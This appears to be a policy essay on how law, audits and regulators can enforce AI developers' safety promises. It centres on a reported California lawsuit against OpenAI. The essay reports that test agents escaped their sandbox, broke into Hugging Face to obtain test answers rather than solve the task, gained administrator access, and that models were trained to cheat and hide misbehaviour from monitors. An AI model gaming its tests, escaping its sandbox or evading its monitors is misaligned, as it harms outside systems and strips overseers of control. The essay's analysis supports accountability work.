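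When a company keeps a promise to pause, it bears the cost of stopping while outsiders get most of the benefit. Promises without penalties have the worst record in these circumstances, both in the chemical industry's emissions and in the frameworks that AI developers have rewritten since 2025. Governments that want to rely on a developer to stop at a dangerous threshold will need inspectors who can tell when it has reached that threshold, and a regulator, insurer or court that will make continuing cost the developer more than stopping.

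## Can general law enforce a voluntary promise?

A company that breaks a voluntary safety commitment can still end up in court. American laws against deceiving customers and investors, injuring people through carelessness and breaking contracts apply to AI developers as they do to other companies. But breaking a safety commitment doesn't by itself violate any of these laws. Whoever sues has to show that the commitment was deceptive, that the company was careless, or that the commitment was part of a contract. Their success often depends on how the commitment is worded.

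### Five routes to court

| Area of law | Who can sue | What they have to prove | What can follow | What can defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, customers who lost money | The company made a statement likely to mislead reasonable people about something important to them | An order to stop, refunds and, in many states, a fine for each violation | The statement was true at the time, or too vague to be true or false |
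| Securities | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A misleading statement that mattered to investors, and for most private fraud claims also intent or recklessness, reliance and a loss | Damages or fines | The statement was a forecast with clear warnings, or only an aspiration |
| Negligence | The person harmed | The company owed them a duty of care, and its carelessness caused the harm | Damages | The harm had another cause, or was purely financial |
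| Contract | The other party, and occasionally someone whom both parties meant to benefit | The promise was part of the contract, and the company broke it | Damages, or sometimes an order to perform | The contract required only "reasonable efforts" |
| Federal procurement | The government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | The company knowingly lied about something that mattered to the decision to pay | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties | The agency knew about the problem and paid anyway |

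A developer that wants to reassure the public about its tests of AI agents could write "We monitor every test", "We will monitor every test" or "We aim to monitor every test". The first is a claim of fact, and one unmonitored test makes it false. The second is about the future, so breaking it doesn't make it a lie. To prove deception, someone would usually have to show that the developer never intended to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after monitoring had stopped. The third is false only if the developer wasn't really trying. "We will" is much easier to enforce in a contract, because the customer doesn't have to prove what the developer intended.

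Courts tend not to hold companies liable for stating aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an investors' claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code he publicly championed. The judges thought that such a code expresses a company's hopes, which investors can't treat as fact. Courts would probably treat a safety framework full of "should" and "may" the same way.

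Privacy policies are the closest precedent for safety frameworks. Many American companies first published them voluntarily, and since the late 1990s the FTC has treated breaking one as deception. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek a fine if the company then breaks the resulting settlement. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken that settlement. Australia's old telephone codes had much the same two-step process, which also delayed penalties.

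Securities law may soon matter more, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to list their shares. Investors who buy newly listed shares can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The legal protection for forecasts also doesn't cover initial public offerings. A sentence about safety therefore carries more legal risk in that document than on the company's website.

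In a negligence case, a safety commitment is mainly evidence of what the company knew and which precautions it considered reasonable. A claim of negligent undertaking comes closer to enforcing the promise. The plaintiff argues that the company took on the job of protecting people, did it carelessly, and so increased the danger or led others to rely on it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit, includes this claim alongside product liability. Courts generally want evidence that the company started the job, which favours a company that made a promise and did nothing.

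The White House pledges and the Accord probably aren't contracts with the public, since the public gave the companies nothing in return. But a hospital that buys an AI service could require the supplier to follow a named version of its own safety framework for the length of the contract. Naming the version would stop the supplier from weakening the promise by rewriting the framework.

Government buyers can also enforce a company's promises, with heavier consequences. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies. This route suits AI safety fairly well, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a safeguard exists only on paper, and whistleblowers who bring successful cases get a share of the money.

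### The attack on Hugging Face

California's case against OpenAI arose from a test of its models' ability to attack computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from outside systems.

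International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The investigators believe an agent guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and went after those instead of solving the problem. It got from the sandbox to an outside computer and from there into Hugging Face, where it exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

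Much of this is undisputed. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and in August it said the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. It has also admitted that it wasn't monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court has ruled on his allegations, which go well beyond the July attack:

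- About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public.
- In June, OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites.
- Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- On 20 September, after OpenAI had announced tighter security, an agent escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until staff stepped in.

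The 80 incidents are losses of control, and most of them may have harmed nobody. Bonta's description of the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" makes it easy to misread the number as 80 successful attacks.

### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and each is a separate ground for a claim. An unlawful practice breaks some other law, but a practice can be unfair without doing so, and courts often decide whether it is unfair by weighing its harm against its benefits. A fraudulent practice is one that is likely to deceive the public. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anybody believed the deception or lost money because of it.

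A fraud claim comes closest to enforcing a promise. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, and says it had trained models that cheat on tasks and hide their misbehaviour from monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

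An assurance of constant oversight is a claim about the present, like "We monitor every test", which is the kind the state can most easily disprove. OpenAI's admission about monitoring makes the assurance even harder to defend. But the assurance's exact wording and date will matter, because OpenAI could argue that it referred to a different set of tests, or that "oversight" never meant watching every agent.

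The other main claim, public nuisance, doesn't require a promise, so OpenAI could face it even if it had never published anything about safety. A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, IBTimes UK reports.

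California has precedent for using nuisance law against a dangerous product. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. But lead paint had poisoned children, whereas the attack on Hugging Face reached five datasets. Bonta therefore has to rely heavily on the harm such agents might do to power grids and hospitals, which a judge may find insufficient.

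Press accounts of the complaint describe no claim under SB 53. Bonta could use a breach of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, but he would have to bring a claim under SB 53 itself to seek that law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The older laws may be easier to use, since SB 53's narrow definition of an incident might not cover an attack that injured nobody.

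### Fines, court orders and OpenAI's reply

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court can also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. Statements on a website are harder to count than brochures given to patients, so nobody can sensibly predict the total for OpenAI.

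Other states set different penalties. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also named Altman, the chief executive, as a defendant, which may influence a company more than a larger fine would.

A court order would probably matter more than the money. Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the conduct. An order could be much more precise than the promise that led to it, and a company that disobeys one risks being held in contempt. But a judge would need expert help to write it, and might require details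 of a testing environment that OpenAI would otherwise soon have replaced.

Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees a second benefit. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), he says that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public.

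OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He denied that the company had stonewalled investigators, and said that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and hadn't found another incident as severe as the July attack. OpenAI has also published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). In his complaint, Bonta dismisses much of what OpenAI sent his office as "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

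Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents, since Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed break-ins by their models. But that is a weak defence against a claim of carelessness, because American judges have accepted since at least 1932 that a whole industry can be careless at once. The 1932 case involved tugboats that lost barges in a storm because they had no working radios. Pusateri's argument works better against a court order, because a rule for one company won't fix a problem that all of them share.

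### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a far more ambitious case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They argue that the companies can't adequately control the systems they are building, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026), which doesn't list Meta as a defendant.

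Both suits rely on California's law of unfair business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI falsely reassured the public. Public Citizen and its allies instead quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and in effect ask the court to accept those warnings as true. Under Bonta's theory, OpenAI could go on developing frontier models if it tested them safely and described the tests honestly. Better promises wouldn't help under the nonprofits' theory, which holds that no developer could keep them.

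The nonprofits also have a harder case to bring, because a private party can use the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property as a result of the practice. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. Another nonprofit sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*), and it may need the same ruling if it relies on that law.

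Even if the nonprofits qualify, California judges can refuse to issue an order under this law when the case would require them to settle a complicated question of economic policy. Whether to halt frontier AI is an extremely complicated one. Bonta's request for secure testing environments is much closer to what courts routinely order.

### How each side could use an audit

California has also partly settled how courts will treat an audit in cases like these. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides for the state to designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), though developers don't have to hire one. Under section 8898.4, in the text published as GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed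 a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The second rule is narrow. It makes the fact of an audit relevant but doesn't mention the audit's result, which a court would presumably handle under the ordinary rules of evidence. Because the rule covers claims of harm, it may not apply when an attorney general alleges only deception.

Imagine that an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence.

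| Audit before the incident | How the developer could use it | How the hospital could use it or answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | An outside expert found that the controls worked, so the company took reasonable care | The auditor examined an earlier version of the model, or never tested the control that failed |
| Unfavourable | The weakness had nothing to do with this incident, or the company had already fixed it | The company knew about the weakness and released the model anyway |

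The unfavourable audit could easily be more powerful evidence than the favourable one. If the auditor warned in March that agents could get around the network controls, and an agent did so in May, the hospital has written proof that the company knew of the risk. That might even support punitive damages, which courts can add when a company consciously disregards other people's safety. A favourable audit helps most when it is recent and covers the model version and danger at issue. Otherwise, it mainly shows that the company was willing to be audited.

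A company might also face a deception claim if it advertises a good audit result too broadly. "Independently audited for safety" would be misleading if the auditor had checked only how the company stores its model weights. The company could face this claim even while using the same audit as its defence against a negligence claim.

This gives a nervous developer some reason to avoid an audit, or to commission one through its lawyers and try to keep the results confidential. An early version of SB 813 would have encouraged audits by giving certified developers much stronger protection against injury claims. That would probably have led to more audits, but also to more demand for lenient auditors. The final wording is safer for injured people, but its effect on developers will be hard to judge until the system exists. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating auditors.

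### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI gave California and Delaware a more enforceable kind of promise in October 2025. The company began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the two states' attorneys general could complicate or possibly halt the plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

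They used that power to bargain over safety. In September 2025, after reports linked ChatGPT to several deaths, Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. They said their offices would enforce that requirement, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter summarising Politico's reporting. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the business arm's directors may consider only the mission,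 not shareholders' financial interests.

This resembles the power in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, under which the Commission can make a company's own proposals binding. The agreement is with an official, who can ask whether the company is keeping it and can go to court without first finding a customer who was harmed. No statute sets a fine for breaking the agreement.

Before the agreement, Bonta said his office cared about the outcome of making ChatGPT safer and would leave the method to the company: "We leave it to them for the how." But the agreement mostly covers process. It specifies who reviews the models and what the directors may consider, but sets no level of safety that a model has to reach. It is therefore far easier for Bonta to find out whether the committee met than whether it made a good decision.

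The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap, because the committee can stop a release but the agents escaped during testing, when one of the models wasn't close to release. Press accounts of the November suit mention no claim that OpenAI broke the agreement. Bonta may be saving that claim for later, or the company may have followed the agreed procedure and still lost control of its agents.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him in May 2026 to reopen the deal (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition says the deal doesn't adequately protect the nonprofit's mission, and cites evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The bargain would also be hard to repeat with other developers. Google and Meta have never been charities, so no attorney general can trade the same kind of approval for their promises.

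### Delay, harm and vague promises

Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is quick for litigation, but a final judgment could still take years. The lead paint case took 19 years from filing to settlement. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation since the attack, but Myrow notes that such investigations can also take years. A court can issue a temporary order much sooner if the danger is urgent. Otherwise, by the time the court rules, OpenAI may have abandoned the testing methods in dispute several models earlier.

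Different authorities may also reach different answers. A group of attorneys general told OpenAI in August that it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania, and 15 states have demanded that the company preserve its records of the attack. If several states sued and won, OpenAI could face conflicting orders about how to run the same test. One federal standard would be simpler, and even a developer might argue for legislation for that reason.

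Proof of harm is mostly a problem for private claims. Safety commitments exist largely to prevent rare disasters, so a company can break one many times before anybody is hurt. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, no one can sue it for negligence. If a foreign state copies a model's weights, the eventual victims may never trace their injuries to the theft. Attorneys general can allege deception without an injured customer, but someone has to discover the deception first. The Los Angeles Times reports that the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta is still complaining that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

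Reliance is also hard to prove. Hardly any ChatGPT users have read OpenAI's safety framework, so few could truthfully say they subscribed because of it. A business customer that asked for the framework before signing a contract would have a much better claim.

Like SB 53, deception law gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The incentive is worse here because general law doesn't require a company to publish a framework, so a cautious lawyer could advise deleting the whole page. According to CBS News, Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, so the same lawyer might suggest fewer public warnings too.

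Courts can treat half-truths as deceptive. A developer that advertises its testing but omits that its model repeatedly escaped the test environment may mislead people even if every sentence is true. Large customers can go further by refusing to buy until the supplier makes a firm commitment in the contract. But the people a frontier model is most likely to endanger often aren't customers, so they have no contract to negotiate.

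## Audits and the public interest

People who can't negotiate a contract with a developer can still benefit if someone independent inspects the company on their behalf. An audit examines whether a company's controls exist and work, judged against stated criteria. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors, Illinois will require them from 2028, and California is working out who may serve as an auditor. A good auditor can establish that a developer kept its promise. But a promise that is easy to keep can protect the public poorly, and hardly any AI law requires an auditor to report that.

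### How an audit works

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that staff will review every alert about an AI agent leaving its test environment within seven days. An audit of that commitment would go roughly like this:

1. The auditor sets the criteria, which are the tests the company has to meet. Here there is only one, that somebody reviewed each alert within seven days.
2. The auditor and the company agree on the scope. It might be every internal test between January and June. If it covered only models already on sale, the auditor would never see the tests of unreleased ones.
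3. The company gives the auditor access to the alert log, the records of each review, the monitoring software and the staff who run it.
4. The auditor gathers evidence by drawing alerts at random and comparing the time of each alert with the time of its review. If 59 out of 59 were on time, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all the reviews were late. The auditor also checks that nobody has deleted alerts from the log.
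5. The auditor gives an opinion. It may be clean, clean apart from stated exceptions, or adverse. The auditor can also decline to give one because the company withheld too much.
6. If reviews were late, the company remedies the cause by an agreed date, and the auditor tests a fresh sample.
7. Someone decides what to publish, which could be the full report, a redacted copy, a summary or nothing.

Suppose every review was on time and the developer gets a clean opinion. The attack on Hugging Face was over within five days, so a developer with this seven-day rule could have received an alert on the first day, reviewed it a week later, after the attack had ended, and still kept its promise. Even if the auditor noticed that the monitoring software misses half of all escapes, the opinion would still be clean, because the developer promised only to review alerts.

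Many real frameworks contain even less that an auditor can check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

### Four places for a public-interest test

A public-interest test makes a decision depend on whether it serves the public, usually by weighing that benefit against burdens on private parties or the need for confidentiality. In an audit system, the test could apply to the audit criteria, the auditor's duty, the decision to open an audit or the decision to publish. Financial auditing and freedom-of-information law offer precedents for all four.

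British company law requires a company's accounts to give a true and fair view of its finances. If the detailed accounting rules would produce a misleading picture, the company has to depart from them and explain why. The auditor therefore can't approve accounts merely because they follow the rules. An AI auditor under a similar law would have to ask whether a seven-day review is quick enough to protect anybody outside the company. Experts would sometimes disagree about such questions, as eminent accountants do about whether accounts are "true and fair", but few would consider seven days quick enough.

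American law makes the public interest part of an auditor's duty. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to let an accounting firm withhold its working papers on a client from the tax authorities. The judges reasoned that a public company's auditor serves as a "public watchdog". It owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public, and must stay fully independent of the client. Since 1995, an auditor who finds serious illegality at a listed company has had to tell its board. If the board doesn't deal with it, a report must reach the Securities and Exchange Commission, from the auditor if necessary. If an AI auditor had a comparable duty and found signs in an alert log that agents had entered a hospital's network, it would have to report them even if the agreed scope had nothing to do with hospitals.

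The decision to open an audit matters because incidents can happen between annual audits. Under one of its disciplinary schemes, Britain's Financial Reporting Council investigates accountants when a case raises important issues affecting the public interest. An AI regulator with a similar power could order a special audit the week after an AI system escapes, and it could leave trivial complaints to the company.

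Freedom-of-information law has the best-developed public-interest test, which governs publication. In Britain, a public body may withhold information about a company if disclosure would harm the company's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, the body must disclose. Suppose a regulator held an audit report showing that agents had escaped 12 times, and the developer objected that it would lose customers if the report were published. An official would have to ask how likely that loss is, how much the public would gain from knowing, and whether a partial release would be enough. The official could well publish the number of escapes and black out the network details that would help an attacker.

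The US Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information without weighing the public interest in disclosure. California's public records law has a general public-interest balancing test, but SB 53 exempts incident reports from that law.

### Which AI laws have one

SB 813, the California law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), includes tests for auditors but no public-interest test. Under the enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, the state must consider whether an organisation that wants to be an IVO can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law doesn't require anyone to decide whether an AI system, or the framework that governs it, serves the public. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement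 of any system.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards, based on existing law, and "advanced" standards for systems that did substantially better. The enacted law instead requires the state to consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, and to report their findings to the legislature.

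AB 1405, California's companion law on registering auditors, also regulates the auditor rather than the result. SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois define the catastrophes they are meant to prevent, but they do not require a developer to show that its framework protects the public well enough.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a public-interest test, though its clearest version doesn't cover general-purpose models. Article 82 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a national authority finds that such a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection", it must require the company to act. That would apply to the equivalent of the seven-day rule. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can open its own evaluation after its scientific advisers warn of a systemic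 risk, which is somewhat like a public-interest test for opening an audit.

A 2001 EU regulation on access to documents also sets a test for publication. The Commission must refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests or undermine an investigation or audit, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". A journalist could use the regulation to request a developer's filings with the AI Office, although its wording makes such a request harder to win than under the British test.

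### Illinois's mandatory audit and California's two laws

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to have an audit. Before Illinois acted, an early version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. In May 2026 the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

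*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, explains that under the Illinois law a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first counts as large. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that fails to publish its framework.

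| | Illinois | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| What does someone judge? | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, and whether its internal controls work | Whether an auditor is expert and independent enough to be an IVO | Controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, and whether it followed its own safety standards |
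| Who chooses and pays? | The developer | The company may pay, at reasonable market rates | Normally the company that wants the audit |
| What protects independence? | No financial interests between developer and auditor, and no pay that depends on the result | No pay that depends on the result, and no control by the company | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of one's own earlier work |
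| Who sees the report? | The public, in redacted form with a summary, and two state agencies | The law doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, but each IVO reports yearly on its methods and funding | The company |

The pay details in the Illinois column come from Morrison Foerster. The table's information on AB 1405 comes from CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's digest, and from a law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026).

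Illinois has the strongest audit duty, but its auditors judge compliance with a law that mostly requires developers to write a framework and follow it. The developer with the seven-day rule would probably pass. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the mandatory recommendations that Levi and colleagues describe concern departures from the act, and making a weak promise does not depart from it.

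Lawyers also give different accounts of what the state will receive. Levi and colleagues write that the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Cooley, another law firm, writes that the developer must give those offices the audit report, and mentions redaction only for the public version. If Cooley is right, officials can see what a company has redacted and question it. Otherwise, they will have to take the company's reasons for secrecy largely on trust. The act also exempts certain information from Illinois's freedom-of-information law, so journalists may not be able to get the redacted material.

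Under California's rules, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, but can apparently do so as soon as it ends. An auditor who hopes to be hired therefore has a reason to please the company during the audit. The restriction is weaker than in an earlier version of AB 1405, which also banned such moves for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law does bar an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the matters under audit.

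The law also exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements on independence and reporting, since California's Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The exemption is reasonable for independence, but an accounting licence does not show whether someone understands how an AI agent escapes a test.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

Governor Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026, as the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents were raising doubts about whether the laws were enough. Nine days later, his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward the main deadlines. The state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of January 2029.

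The order also gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have IVOs on site in their labs for periodic audits;
- requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing;
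- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more losses of control.

Under the second of these, developers' documents would have been verified against standards that an IVO had judged adequate, so a private auditor would have helped choose the criteria as well as apply them.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the day of the deadline, and Newsom presented it two days later. It would have the state choose the criteria instead of companies or auditors. The state would set baseline standards for every large developer, and independent testing would cover training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and send regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency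 shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). If the state required a review within hours, which it could, the developer with the seven-day period would fail.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise, and should consider assigning auditors to developers itself. The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. Because the money would go to CalCompute, the surcharge wouldn't make auditors less dependent on their clients. It would also make each extra week of auditing slightly more expensive.

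None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, supports state standards and independent verification. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, wants the plan enacted quickly. He points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028, the month Illinois's audits begin. A special session or an urgency clause could bring it into force sooner, though the clause needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

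### How much assurance can an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most complete proposal for such audits. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The evaluation could expose a weak commitment, but only if other developers do better. If every company reviews its alerts weekly, for example, a comparison with best practice won't reveal a problem.

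The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, and a sound test of one model may not reveal bad decisions about the next. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

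The proposal distinguishes four AI Assurance Levels according to how far a reader can rely on the conclusion:

- Level 1 is the best that auditors do today. They depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, so that they rely less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the organisation. The leading developers should reach it in the near term.
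- Level 3 takes still fewer of the company's assurances for granted.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The two upper audit levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor can guarantee to catch a developer determined to hide something. Legislators can partly make up for this by protecting whistleblowers and punishing lies to auditors, neither of which depends on better technology. They could also require every audit report to state its level, because a member of the public who reads "independently audited" may well assume the fourth level when the auditor worked at the first.

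An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they change. For example, a clean opinion on the alert system might lapse when the company replaces its monitoring software. They suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated checks in between. Illinois's annual audit provides only the periodic review.

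Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain work or influence if governments adopted the proposal. The law firms that comment on audits have an interest too. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, and Cooley advertises its experience of guiding clients through new audit systems. These interests are a better reason to doubt both groups' estimates of how much auditing the industry needs than to doubt what they say about the technical problems. The proposal openly describes what auditors can't yet do.

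### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting factories choose their auditors

Illinois and California both let a developer choose and pay its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how that arrangement affects the accuracy of audits. Gujarat requires an annual environmental audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. Traditionally, each factory hired its own auditor, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing the client.

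Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

1. Factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
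2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the factories soon after the auditor's visit and took the same measurements again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made up passing readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors.

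The factories' emissions also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest audits seem to have worked because the regulator read them and had the power to act on them.

Because factories were randomly assigned, this is much stronger evidence than most studies of regulation provide. But the experiment changed four things nearly at the same time, so it can't show which mattered most. A legislature that adopted only the central fund might get much less than the full effect.

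### Could AI audits work the same way?

AI evaluators already describe the pressure that Gujarat's auditors were under. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want a company to let them back in. In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, compares AI auditing with the credit-rating business before 2008, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

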